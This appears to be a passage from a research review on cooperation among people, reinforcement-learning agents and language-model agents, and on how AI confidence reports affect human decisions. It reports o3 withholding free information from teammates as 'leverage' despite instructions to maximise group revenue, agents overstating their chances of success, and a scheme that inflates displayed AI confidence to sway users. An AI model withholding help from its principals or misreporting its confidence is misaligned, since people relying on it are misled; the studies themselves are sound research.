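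In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the theory in the laboratory and concluded that it appears to be a good predictive model of how people behave. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation also becomes possible if the number of rounds is very slightly short of being common knowledge.

### Neighbours who misjudge their own payoffs

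Players in one evolutionary model need an error to sustain cooperation. In *Reciprocity-based cooperative phalanx maintained by overconfident players*, Szolnoki and Chen (2018) placed players on a grid, where each plays with four neighbours and either always cooperates or always defects. In the version worked out here, two cooperators get 1 point each, a defector gets 1.1 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero.

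Players sometimes compare their total payoff with a neighbour's and may copy the neighbour's strategy, with a probability that rises steeply as the neighbour's advantage grows. Overconfident players think their own payoff is, say, 20% higher than it is, and underconfident players think it is 20% lower. All players judge their neighbours' payoffs correctly.

Consider a cooperator next to a defector, each with three cooperating neighbours. The cooperator earns 3 and the defector earns 3.3. Szolnoki and Chen's formula gives these chances of copying when the two compare payoffs:

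| How players judge their own payoff | Cooperator copies defector | Defector copies cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Accurately | 95% | 5% |
| 20% too high | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 20% too low | over 99.9% | 97% |

Overconfidence makes everyone slower to change, but it hurts defectors more because they had been spreading quickly. Cooperators can then stay in compact clusters and earn most of their points from one another. A defector at the edge of a cluster may have only one cooperating neighbour and earn 1.1. Even an overconfident defector in that position almost always copies a cooperator who earns 3.

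Underconfidence helps for the opposite reason, because everyone copies more readily. This barely helps defectors, who were already winning most comparisons, but it lets cooperators win many too. In the simulations with these payoffs, cooperators died out among accurate players but survived among overconfident and underconfident ones. Overconfident populations cooperated more than underconfident ones, and overconfident players took over when all three kinds competed.

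The result depends on several conditions. The bias must be moderate, because players with a very large bias never change strategy. The copying rule must respond sharply to small differences in payoff, and the benefit disappears when copying is too random. Players must also keep the same neighbours, because if they meet at random, defectors win however players judge their own payoffs.

These players overestimate what they have just earned, but they don't reason about the game or predict anything. The error matters only because it makes them reluctant to change. Accurate players would behave identically if they treated a neighbour as more successful only when he earned at least 20% more than they did. As in Johnson and Fowler's model of contests, the false belief has the same effect as a rule of behaviour.

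### Language models that reason more and give less

Experiments with language models raise the question of whether better reasoning undermines cooperation in practice. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) takes its title from a human study in which people who decided quickly gave more to their group than those who decided slowly. Researchers still dispute what that study shows.

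Li and Shirado first had GPT-4o play one round of a four-player public goods game. Each player either keeps its points or gives them to a project that doubles them and divides the total equally among all four players. The group gains from each contribution, but the contributor gets back only half of what it gives.

GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 when it had to work through 15 reasoning steps first. Five or six steps were enough to cause most of the drop. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer lowered its contributions by 58%.

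The content of the steps may explain some of this. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last of the five was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A model that follows such a plan is pursuing a goal written into the plan, which is different from concluding through careful thought that it should keep its points.

Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies, again with 100 trials per game. The table shows how many times each model cooperated.

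| Model without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 and 16 | 96 and 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 and 3 | 100 and 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 3 and 0 | 23 and 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100 and 96 | 99 and 93 |

Reasoning models cooperated less in every family, but the size of the difference varied greatly. Claude still cooperated almost every time after thinking, and DeepSeek-V3 seldom cooperated even without reasoning, so reasoning can't be the only factor. GPT-4o and o1 are also separately trained models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of thinking longer.

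Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds, telling the models only that future interactions were uncertain. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of its contributions, but groups with more o1 agents earned less in total. In groups with two of each, 57.5% of agents cooperated at first, and this fell below 50% as GPT-4o gave less and o1 gave somewhat more. Kate's extra step of reasoning likewise raised her own payoff and lowered the total.

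### Seven agents who can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a longer game in which agents could punish and reward one another. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens, chose between a group that allowed punishment and reward and one that didn't, and decided how much to give to its group's common pool. The experimenters multiplied each pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to deduct three from another agent or give it one.

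The prompts explained the rules but gave the agents no goal. Four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, with Llama 3.3 70B contributing the most. Two reasoning models contributed much less: o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens and o1-preview 9.2. People in the experiment that inspired the study contributed 18.3.

In o3-mini, a third reasoning model, more reasoning instead went with more cooperation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran it at three levels of reasoning effort, and it contributed 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high.

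But larger contributions didn't make the high-effort agents richer. They earned about 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed, punished or rewarded anyone. They used punishment almost as often as reward, which probably destroyed much of what their contributions created. GPT-4o agents, which used only rewards, earned the most, at about 48.

### Agents who withhold free help

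Selfishness can't explain every failure to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed the dilemma by letting agents help each other at no loss to themselves. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information. Other agents held most of the pieces an agent needed, and an agent that sent a piece kept its own copy. Every agent was instructed to maximise the group's total revenue.

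A simple program completed about 204 tasks by asking for every missing piece, granting every request and submitting each task as soon as it was finished. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of this total, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65% and o3-mini reached 50%. OpenAI's o3, a more capable model than o3-mini, reached only 17%. Across all eight models tested, general capability had almost no correlation with performance.

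To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated parts of the job. When the system granted all requests automatically, o3 reached 95% of the program's result, so it knew how to ask for information and submit its work. When the system made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15%. In 39% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage. It called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although there was nothing to bargain for.

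The test doesn't perfectly separate unwillingness from inability. With automated requests, o3-mini fell from 50% to 17%, which is odd if the system had only taken over part of its work. The large number of requests may have confused it. But o3's notes suggest that it misunderstood the situation and acted as if it were competing. That error harmed the group without benefiting the agent that made it.

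Better reasoners did not always cooperate less in these experiments. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, was the best helper of the eight models. All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their results may be weak evidence of how today's leading models behave.

### Beliefs that can't change the choice

The three studies also provide almost no evidence about calibration. They compared models or amounts of reasoning, but didn't compare the agents' stated probabilities with what happened. Whether a model gives its points away or keeps them doesn't show how accurately it estimates the chance that the others will give theirs away.

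Such an error wouldn't matter to a self-interested player in a public goods game played once. With four players and a doubled pool, each point contributed returns half a point to the contributor whatever the others give, so no belief about them would make giving worthwhile. GPT-4o's generosity must therefore come from something else, such as concern for the group or a habit of choosing the cooperative option.

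A selfish player would contribute if she falsely believed that the project multiplied contributions by more than four, when it really doubles them. If she thought it tripled them, she would still expect to get back only three-quarters of a point for each point she gave, so she would give nothing. Overconfidence therefore has no effect here until it is large enough to make her give everything. In the teamwork example, even slightly overestimating one's own ability produced some extra effort.

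Beliefs about others matter more when the same agents meet repeatedly, as Kreps and colleagues show. To learn whether miscalibration helps, researchers would need to ask agents in a repeated game how likely their partners are to reciprocate. They could then vary that belief while keeping the model, its goal and its reasoning effort the same.

### Fines and concern for the other player

Kate and Liam could escape their dilemma with an enforceable agreement to pay a fine for defecting. Suppose the fine is 2.5 points. If Liam cooperates, Kate gets 3 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and loses 1.5 by defecting. Both therefore cooperate in every round, including the last, and neither pays the fine. With the fine, better reasoning helps them see they should cooperate.

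Kate and Liam would also cooperate if each cared enough about the other. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, model agents who give some weight to the other player's payoff and the rest to their own. With the payoffs used here, a weight above 40% is enough for both to cooperate. If Kate gives Liam's payoff a weight of 45%, mutual cooperation is worth 3 to her, and exploiting him is worth 0.55 × 5 = 2.75. She would cooperate even if he defected, because his 5 points would be worth 2.25 to her and mutual defection would be worth only 1.

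Salahshour and Couzin describe such agents as having a distorted perception of their payoffs. But Kate needn't be wrong about anything, since she can know exactly what each of them will get and care about both.

Evolution produces this concern only under certain conditions. Agents in the model reproduce according to their own payoffs, and they know how altruistic their partners are. Altruism can then raise an agent's own payoff if others cooperate with altruists and defect against selfish partners. With the other payoffs unchanged, such conditional cooperators exist only if mutual cooperation gives each player more than 4 points, and Kate and Liam each get 3. A designer can give agents the necessary concern directly.

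Telling agents to pursue the group's interest may not be enough to make them cooperate, however. Every agent in Yadav and colleagues' study had instructions to maximise the group's revenue, but o3 still withheld information. A bonus for each piece of information shared, worth a tenth of a task's value, nearly tripled the number of tasks o3 completed. Explicit instructions on what to request, send and submit raised that number by 83%. The bonus made little difference for Claude Sonnet 4, which already helped readily.

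### Eight sets of market rules

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) compared several such remedies in a simulated market. Eighteen agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and could benefit only from the other two. A unit cost 1 point to make and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it. In any trade, an agent could take the other's goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen prompted the agents to maximise their own totals and told them that they owed each other no loyalty.

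The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight sets of rules. After round 50, Ng and Shen gradually added programmed cheats, until there were 16. The table shows the average points the original agents earned.

| Rule added to free communication | First 50 rounds, before the cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral mediator | 359 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to change trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
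| Regulator with automatic fines | 318 | 1,288 |
| None | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with penalties | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints procedure | 206 | 852 |
| Paid punishment | 189 | 685 |

The mediator was free, and if both sides of a trade used it, neither could cheat. Agents used it for 58% of trades, and Ng and Shen report no cheating in the rest. Contracts did worse than no added rule. Agents had to propose, review and sign each contract, which many never did, and they broke 21% of the contracts that came due. The fine in Kate and Liam's example works perfectly because agreeing to it takes no effort and nobody can avoid paying.

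Ng and Shen say paid punishment did poorly because agents left the punishing to others. This can't be the whole explanation. If nobody had punished anyone, agents should have earned about as much as they did with no added rule, but they earned 41% less even before the cheats arrived. They may have spent heavily on punishing one another, and each point spent took three from its target.

The market with no added rule didn't collapse, even though DeepSeek-V3 had cooperated in only three of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas. In the market, agents traded repeatedly with the same seven to nine neighbours and remembered who had cheated them. An agent that cheated could lose a useful partner, so even a selfish agent had a reason to be honest. Ng and Shen also describe CoopEval, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues in which all the language models defected in every dilemma unless the game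 included a mechanism such as repetition, reputation, contracts or mediation.

The exact ranking is uncertain because Ng and Shen ran each market only once. When they replaced the programmed cheats with language models that had simple instructions to cause harm, honest agents earned 14% more. Ng and Shen suggest that these saboteurs accidentally created useful trades, but the difference may also be chance. If chance can cause differences that large, the order of the middle rows means little. The mediator's 29% lead over the market with no added rule is more convincing. The lead also held under the most damaging instructions Ng and Shen found, which cut honest agents' earnings by 13%.

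In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that greater capability alone won't bring cooperation and that developers should design institutions along with the agents. But institutions that help agents cooperate can also help them collude against everyone else. Dou and colleagues' trading programs solved a dilemma among themselves by learning to trade less aggressively, at the expense of the other people in the market.

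## Optimistic learners in cooperative reinforcement learning

Kate and Liam failed to cooperate because each could gain at the other's expense. Agents that share every reward can also miss the best outcome, because each has to find out what works while its partner is still learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and learns to prefer the actions that did well. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) distinguishes agents that learn the value of combinations of actions from independent learners, which ignore one another. An independent learner treats its partners as part of its surroundings. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that this is correct only while the partners' behaviour stays fixed.

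### The Climb Game

A small game from Claus and Boutilier shows what can go wrong. Mia chooses a row and Noah chooses a column at the same time. Both receive the payoff in that cell, and neither sees what the other chose.

| | Noah chooses A | Noah chooses B | Noah chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia chooses A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Mia chooses B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Mia chooses C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose both start by choosing at random. Mia's average payoff is (11 − 30 + 0) / 3, or about −6.3, from A, −5.7 from B and 1.7 from C. Noah's averages for A, B and C are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. If both learn these averages accurately, both move to C and earn 5. Mia then finds that B earns 6 when Noah chooses C, so she switches to B. Noah follows her, and both earn 7. They stay there because if either tried A alone, both would get −30.

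*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2019) discusses this failure, usually called relative overgeneralization. Agents settle on an inferior outcome because the actions that lead to it do better on average across the partner's actions.

More data would not help Mia, since her averages are already right. If Noah splits his other choices evenly between B and C, A is her best action only when he chooses it more than 61% of the time, and he has no reason to do that until she chooses A herself. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025), which is about giving agents more representative data, runs into the same problem. In most of the games it considers, following even a perfect estimate of how to improve would lead agents away from the best joint outcome at the start of training,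 so its experiments use altered rewards in some games.

### Learning less from bad results

The trading programs described earlier used Q-learning. In a game with a single decision, a Q-learning agent that receives a payoff r changes Q, its estimate for the action it chose, by the rule

Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where the learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. In longer tasks, r also includes the estimated value of whatever comes next. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes several ways to make this rule optimistic, most of them more than a decade old.

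Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000, never lowers an estimate:

Q ← max(Q, r).

Mia then judges each action by the best result it has produced, which is 11 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C. Noah also ranks A first, so both choose it. If several joint outcomes were equally good, the two might still aim for different ones. To prevent this, the algorithm has each agent remember the action that last raised its best estimate. Both see the same reward at the same time, so they remember actions from the same joint outcome.

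Hysteretic Q-learning (Matignon and colleagues, 2007) still learns from bad results, but more slowly. It uses the learning rate α when r is above Q and a smaller rate, β, when r is below it. If β is a tenth of α and Noah chooses at random, Mia's estimate for A settles at about 6.7. The payoff of 11 is 4.3 above this estimate, while the payoffs of −30 and 0 are a combined 43.3 below it. Because the payoffs below the estimate count only a tenth as much, the upward and downward changes balance.

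| How Mia learns | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Estimate for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages all results | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 |
| Hysteretic, with β a tenth of α | 6.7 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Keeps the best result | 11 | 7 | 5 |

Against a partner who chooses at random, both players rank A first if β is less than a seventh of α.

Lenient learning starts out optimistic and gradually becomes ordinary averaging. The agent ignores a bad result with probability 1 − e^(−KT), where K is a constant and T is a "temperature" that falls each time the agent tries that action in that situation. If K is 2, the agent ignores 86% of bad results when T is 1, but only 18% when T has fallen to 0.1. Ideally, Noah has learned to choose A by the time Mia starts counting every result, so her average for A is close to 11. If her optimism fades too soon, she returns to the averages that led her to choose C.

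### Optimism in policy gradients

These rules were designed for small tables of estimates and work less well when a neural network replaces the table. Deep Q-learning already tends to overestimate values, and optimism can make this worse. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, trained hysteretic agents on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In the layouts where they varied the degree of optimism, the most optimistic agents had the highest estimates and the worst results. Overestimation is still a problem, and *QSIM* (2026) proposes a way to reduce it in multi-agent Q-learning, using the Climb Game as a test.

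Zhao and colleagues instead made the policy update optimistic. A policy-gradient method directly adjusts the probability of each action based on its advantage, which is how much better the result was than expected. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Zhao and colleagues replaced every negative advantage with zero, so a worse-than-expected result no longer counts against the action. The estimate of what to expect still follows what the agents earn, which keeps it from inflating.

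The method beat strong alternatives on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the rest. Over 25 rounds of the Climb Game it scored 275 points, or 11 per round. MAPPO, the widely used method it modifies, scored 175, or 7 per round. Two methods that encourage agents to explore more widely also scored 175, so more exploration alone was not enough. However, the optimistic agents learned more slowly at first on simulated robots, because they discarded useful information from bad results.

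### When the reward itself is random

Optimism helps in the Climb Game because the bad results come from a partner who hasn't learned yet. Palmer and colleagues also describe a version where both choosing B yields 14 or 0 with equal probability, which still averages 7. An agent that remembers only the best result of each action values B at 14 and A at 11, so both players choose B and earn 7 on average. Hysteretic agents can make the same mistake. If β is a tenth of α and both players have settled on B, their estimate for B rises to 12.7, above the maximum of 11 for A.

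*Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer and Bloembergen, 2018) describes a task in which two agents had to carry an object together to one of two drop zones. One zone always gave a reward of 0.8. The other gave 1 with probability 60% and 0.4 otherwise, an average of 0.76. Hysteretic agents whose β was 0.7 times α found the better zone in only 17 of 40 runs. A likely reason is that their update rule values the random zone at about 0.81, just above the certain 0.8. To rank the zones correctly, β would have to be more than 0.75 times α, but agents with β above 0.7 times α often failed to carry the object together. The optimism they needed to cooperate was enough to make them overvalue the random zone.

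Lenient agents did better because they can be forgiving early and accurate later. They found the better zone in 75% of runs with a standard exploration method, and in all 40 runs with the best settings. Finding those settings took a lot of searching, and the final adjustment added about 1.7 million training steps per run. Sheng, Li and colleagues (2023) consider lenient methods impractical for complex tasks in *Negotiated Reasoning* because they have so many settings to tune.

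A better solution is to separate a partner's mistakes from bad luck. Palmer and colleagues turned the Climb Game into a task in which two firefighters each pick up an explosive, an extinguisher or a fire blanket before they reach a fire. For each item, their method estimates the range of rewards that occurs when the two choices fit together, discards attempts that end below this range, and averages the rest. In the version with 14 or 0, such an agent would ignore the −30s but count the 0s. Agents trained this way mostly settled on the best pair of items, even with random rewards. However, the method can tell bad luck from a mismatch only if even the worst luck gives a higher reward than a mismatch. Amato describes another approach, in which an agent learns the whole distribution of results and changes its estimate less after a result that looks improbable, since the partner may have been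 experimenting.

### What the estimate is about

Whether any of this is miscalibration depends on what the estimates are supposed to predict. If Mia values A at 11, she acts as if Noah were certain to choose A. Her estimate is badly wrong for the next round if Noah is still choosing at random, since he then has only a one in three chance of picking A, but it is exactly right about what A will bring once both have learned. Amato notes that in tasks without chance events, where every agent sees the full situation, distributed Q-learning arrives at the same values as a single learner that controls all the agents. When rewards are random, the estimate can stay wrong however much the agents practice. For example, Mia may value B at 14 when it brings only 7 on average.

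The estimate for A comes true partly because Mia acts on it. If she keeps choosing A, Noah's own accurate averages become 11 for A, −30 for B and 0 for C, so he chooses A too. One optimist is therefore enough if she persists. She could also persist without any false belief. Suppose both now choose B and earn 7 per round, and that if Mia switched to A, Noah would choose at random for 20 rounds before switching too. Each would lose about 267 points over those rounds compared with staying on B, then gain 4 points in every later round. If they will play at least 87 more rounds, a calibrated Mia who has seen the 11 once should choose A and wait for Noah to switch.

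In the teamwork example, each worker ignored a benefit to the teammate, and overconfidence made up for this. Mia and Noah receive identical payoffs, so neither has a selfish reason to ignore the other's gain. Their optimism makes up for a different fault, treating each other's present behaviour as permanent.

The bias also belongs to the learning rule, so a developer can drop it when training ends. They can hold both agents' behaviour constant, run more rounds and replace the optimistic estimates with plain averages. This would correct Mia's estimate for B from 14 to 7. It wouldn't show her that A is better, because that requires testing both agents on A together.

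### Risk-seeking with accurate beliefs

Recent work makes it clearer that optimism of this kind needs no false belief. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as a taste for risk. Applied to the Climb Game, their approach ranks each action by

(1/k) × ln(average of e^(k × payoff)),

where k sets how much extra weight good outcomes get. When k is close to zero this is the ordinary average, and when k is very large it is the best result. If k is 1 and Noah chooses at random, Mia values A at 9.9, B at 6.2 and C at 3.9. She can know that he chooses each action a third of the time and still prefer A.

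The extra weight has no effect once the agents stop choosing at random. Zhang and colleagues show that the optimistic value then equals the true value. If Noah always chooses A, for example, only one payoff is possible, and the formula gives 11. But the extra weight still matters when the reward itself is random. For an even chance of 14 or 0, the formula gives 13.3. A risk-seeking agent with accurate beliefs can therefore still make the same mistake as distributed Q-learning.

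The practical gain so far is small. Zhang and colleagues had two agents tilt a table to keep a ball at its centre. Their best version averaged 169.2 over ten runs, compared with 167.9 for hysteretic Q-learning and 167.1 for ordinary Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning's scores varied from run to run by more than these differences.

### Sharing information in training

Optimism is unnecessary if one program trains both players and keeps a separate estimate for each of the nine cells. The highest estimate is 11, so the program has both players choose A. Its estimates can all be accurate, including an estimate of 7 for a cell that pays 14 or 0. However, the number of cells grows quickly with the number of agents, and ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions. Amato describes a compromise, now the most common approach, in which agents share information during training but act alone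 afterwards.

The result depends on what the agents share. MAPPO, one of these methods, still earned only 7 per round. Its shared component estimates how good a situation is overall, and the Climb Game has just one situation, so the component provides a single number. Each agent still learns from the average results of its own actions and has no record of which combination of actions produced the 11.

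Agents can also succeed with little optimism if they see each other's choices. Once Noah knows that Mia has chosen A, his best reply is A. In the firefighting task, hysteretic agents with little optimism (β at 0.7 or 0.9 times α) reached the best outcome in many runs when each could watch the other pick up its equipment, but in only two runs when they could not. But some of the more optimistic agents did better when they could not see each other choose.

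Sheng and colleagues had agents negotiate over their actions during training. They proved that, under certain conditions, relative overgeneralization disappears if each agent's model of its partners matches both their best actions and their actual ones. Mia then values A at 11 because she correctly expects Noah to choose it.

### Pessimism about a partner

When effort reduces the reward of the agent that makes it, pessimism about a partner can be useful. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two agents, Mia and Noah, each receive 1 if at least one of them works, and each agent that works loses 0.4. Mia does better by working only if the chance that Noah works is below 60%, so optimism about him makes her idle. If Noah works reliably, her idleness doesn't hurt the pair, which earns 1.6 in total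 when one works and 1.2 when both do. But if two agents that have learned to rely on others meet, neither works and they earn nothing.

Qu and colleagues made agents cautious by training each one with an imaginary partner that behaved somewhat worse than the real one. In a version of Overcooked where each agent was penalized for its own movements, ordinary training left one agent in the pair idle in all 30 runs. The cautious agents both worked, earned more reward and kept their performance with unfamiliar partners. In a game of tag, they did slightly worse with their usual partners but better with new ones.

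The approach also helped small language models that debated school mathematics problems in pairs. Compared with ordinary training, it raised the share of problems both models got right by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on the pair. The cautious models were less likely to both end up wrong when only one had started with the right answer.

As in Zhang and colleagues' method, the bias is a weight in the training objective, so the agents don't have to misjudge how reliable their partners are. But a designer needs to know why partners fail. In the Climb Game, enough caution would lead Mia to choose C, where her worst payoff is 0, and she would never find the payoff of 11.

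## Confidence reports passed to people and to other AI agents

Mia's optimism affected Noah only through the actions she chose. But an agent that reports its confidence gives others a number to act on. Depending on that number, a doctor may accept the agent's answer or order another test, and a second agent may build on the report or search again. If the number is wrong, whoever relies on it can make a mistake they would otherwise have avoided.

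### Agents that overrate their own work

Kaddour and colleagues studied AI agents that estimated their chances of success before, during and after each task. Some expected to succeed 77% of the time but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task separated successes from failures better than those made after reviewing the finished work, even though the agents knew less beforehand. Agents instructed to look for bugs gave the best calibrated estimates. An agent that reviews its own work may treat the reasoning that produced it as further evidence that the work is right.

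Arguing can also raise an agent's confidence. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 three-round policy debates among ten language models. After every speech, each model privately stated its chance of winning. Since only one side can win, calibrated estimates would average 50%. The models' estimates averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones.

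In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at least 75% confident of winning. Prasad and Nguyen call this logically impossible. It is strictly possible in a single debate, because each side had seen its own closing speech but not its opponent's, so the two were judging different evidence. But that difference can't explain an average final confidence of 83.3%.

When models debated copies of themselves, their confidence that they would win rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even models that were told their chance was exactly 50% started there and ended at 57.1%. When both sides could see each other's estimates, confidence rose from 63.5% to 74.2%, almost the same as when the estimates were private. If the models had been bluffing, their public estimates would probably have been higher, so they were probably mistaken about their chances. College debaters in an earlier study were about as overconfident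 on average, at 65%, but their estimates varied much more. The models date from early 2025 or before, and a debater with an assigned side may judge its chances differently from an agent looking for the truth.

### Advice shown as more confident than it is

An experiment in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found that inflated confidence can help the people who read it. Participants answered questions with two possible answers, such as which period a painting came from or whether a comment was sarcastic. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. They earned more for confidence in right answers and less for confidence in wrong ones. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated.

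In the first round of data collection, the advice was right about 80% of the time, and participants knew this. Alone, they were right 64–73% of the time, depending on the task. After seeing the advice, they changed their response only about half the time and were right 74–77% of the time, so on average they would have done better by copying the advice.

Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict when people would respond to advice and by how much. They used it to find the best way of adjusting the displayed confidence. The adjustment works on log-odds, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the recommended answer. If the advice has log-odds A, the display shows

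α × A + β,

converted back to a probability. The recommended answer stays the same, and more confident advice still looks more confident. If α and β are both 1, even advice that is barely better than a coin toss appears at least 73% confident. The best β turned out to be large, because people tended to ignore advice that looked unsure.

New participants in the United States saw either the original or the adjusted advice. The adjusted advice raised their accuracy and confidence in the right answer on nearly all four tasks. When Vodrahalli and colleagues used the same adjustment on two tasks in Britain, accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher than with the original advice. The gain was 8.5 points for paintings, where the advice was 90% accurate, and 1.7 points for recognising cities, where it was 87% accurate.

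Vodrahalli and colleagues say their method can mislead users and isn't suitable for practical use. They tested no experts and assumed that people's reactions to the advice stay the same over time. The advice was also better than the participants' own judgment, so almost anything that made them follow it more often would have helped.

### A false belief or a number adjusted for its reader

Suppose Olivia answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time. A model that is right 80% of the time gives her its answer and reports 80% confidence. If their mistakes are independent, the model is right in 63% of the cases where they disagree, so she should switch to its answer. But Olivia discounts the model's confidence by treating the square root of the stated odds as the real odds, so 80%, or 4 to 1, counts as only 2 to 1. This is less than the 7 to 3 odds she gives her own answer, so she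 never switches and is still right 70% of the time.

If the model displays 94%, or 16 to 1, Olivia treats it as 4 to 1, or 80%. She now switches whenever they disagree, and is right 80% of the time. The exaggeration cancels her discount, so she acts on the model's own estimate, which is still 80%. The benefit therefore doesn't require the agent to believe anything false.

This adjustment requires the agent to start from an accurate estimate. An agent that believes the figure is 77% when it is really 22% can't make the adjustment, because it doesn't know which figure Olivia should act on.

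The adjustment must also suit the reader. The one that suits Olivia has an α of 2 and a β of 0 in Vodrahalli and colleagues' formula, so when the model is 65% sure, it displays 78%. Olivia reads that as 65% and correctly keeps her own answer, because she is right 70% of the time. Paul is also right 70% of the time, but he takes the 78% at face value. He switches to the model's answer and is right on 65% of such questions instead of 70%. Anyone who later uses the displayed figure for another purpose, such as deciding which answers need checking, will be misled as Paul was.

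Olivia may also discount the model's answers further if she notices that those marked 94% are right only 80% of the time. The model's stated confidence would then have to be even higher to have the same effect. A designer could instead tell her that the model is right more often than she is, and that she should usually follow it when they disagree. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants knew that the advice was 80% accurate and still didn't follow it often enough, but they got no feedback on their own accuracy, so they may not have realised how much more accurate the advice was than their own answers.

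### Evidence against inflated confidence

A later experiment is closer to Paul's case. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to recognise cities in photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's displayed confidence averaged 70% for a third of the participants and either 60% or 80% for the others.

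| Average confidence displayed | How often people adopted the advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

As in Vodrahalli and colleagues' study, overconfident advice was more persuasive, but this time people followed more of the wrong advice. Only about a quarter of those who saw the inflated confidence figures realised they were too high.

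Differences in the accuracy of the advice may partly explain why the two studies disagree, though their tasks and participants also differed. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' simulations, inflating the stated confidence raised people's accuracy by 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate, 1.9 points when it was 79% accurate, and 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate. If that trend continues, inflation should have no effect or do some harm when the advice is 70% accurate.

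Li and colleagues also told another 126 participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them feedback on its answers during practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised that it was miscalibrated. Those with the overconfident AI adopted less of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice, and their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not significantly more than before. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its confidence figures, although the answers were no less accurate. A warning is therefore a poor replacement for accurate confidence figures, at least after so little practice.

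*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, AAAI conference, 2026) appears to provide stronger evidence against miscalibration. The experimenters gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, along with advice scripted to be right half the time and labelled with high, medium or low confidence. Advice with what they call calibrated confidence raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, compared with only 2 for advice with miscalibrated confidence. Miscalibrated confidence also made people more likely to accept wrong advice (automation bias) and much more likely to reject right advice (conservatism bias).

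But in the puzzle study, "miscalibrated" means high confidence in wrong answers and low confidence in right ones. Vodrahalli and colleagues' adjustment never does this, because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. Each participant in the puzzle study also saw a mix of both kinds of advice. If people follow confident advice and ignore hesitant advice, they will gain in the "calibrated" cases and little or nothing in the others, which is roughly what happened. The study shows that people rely heavily on stated confidence and can't tell when it is backwards. Li and colleagues' study is better evidence on uniform exaggeration.

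### A second agent that reads the report

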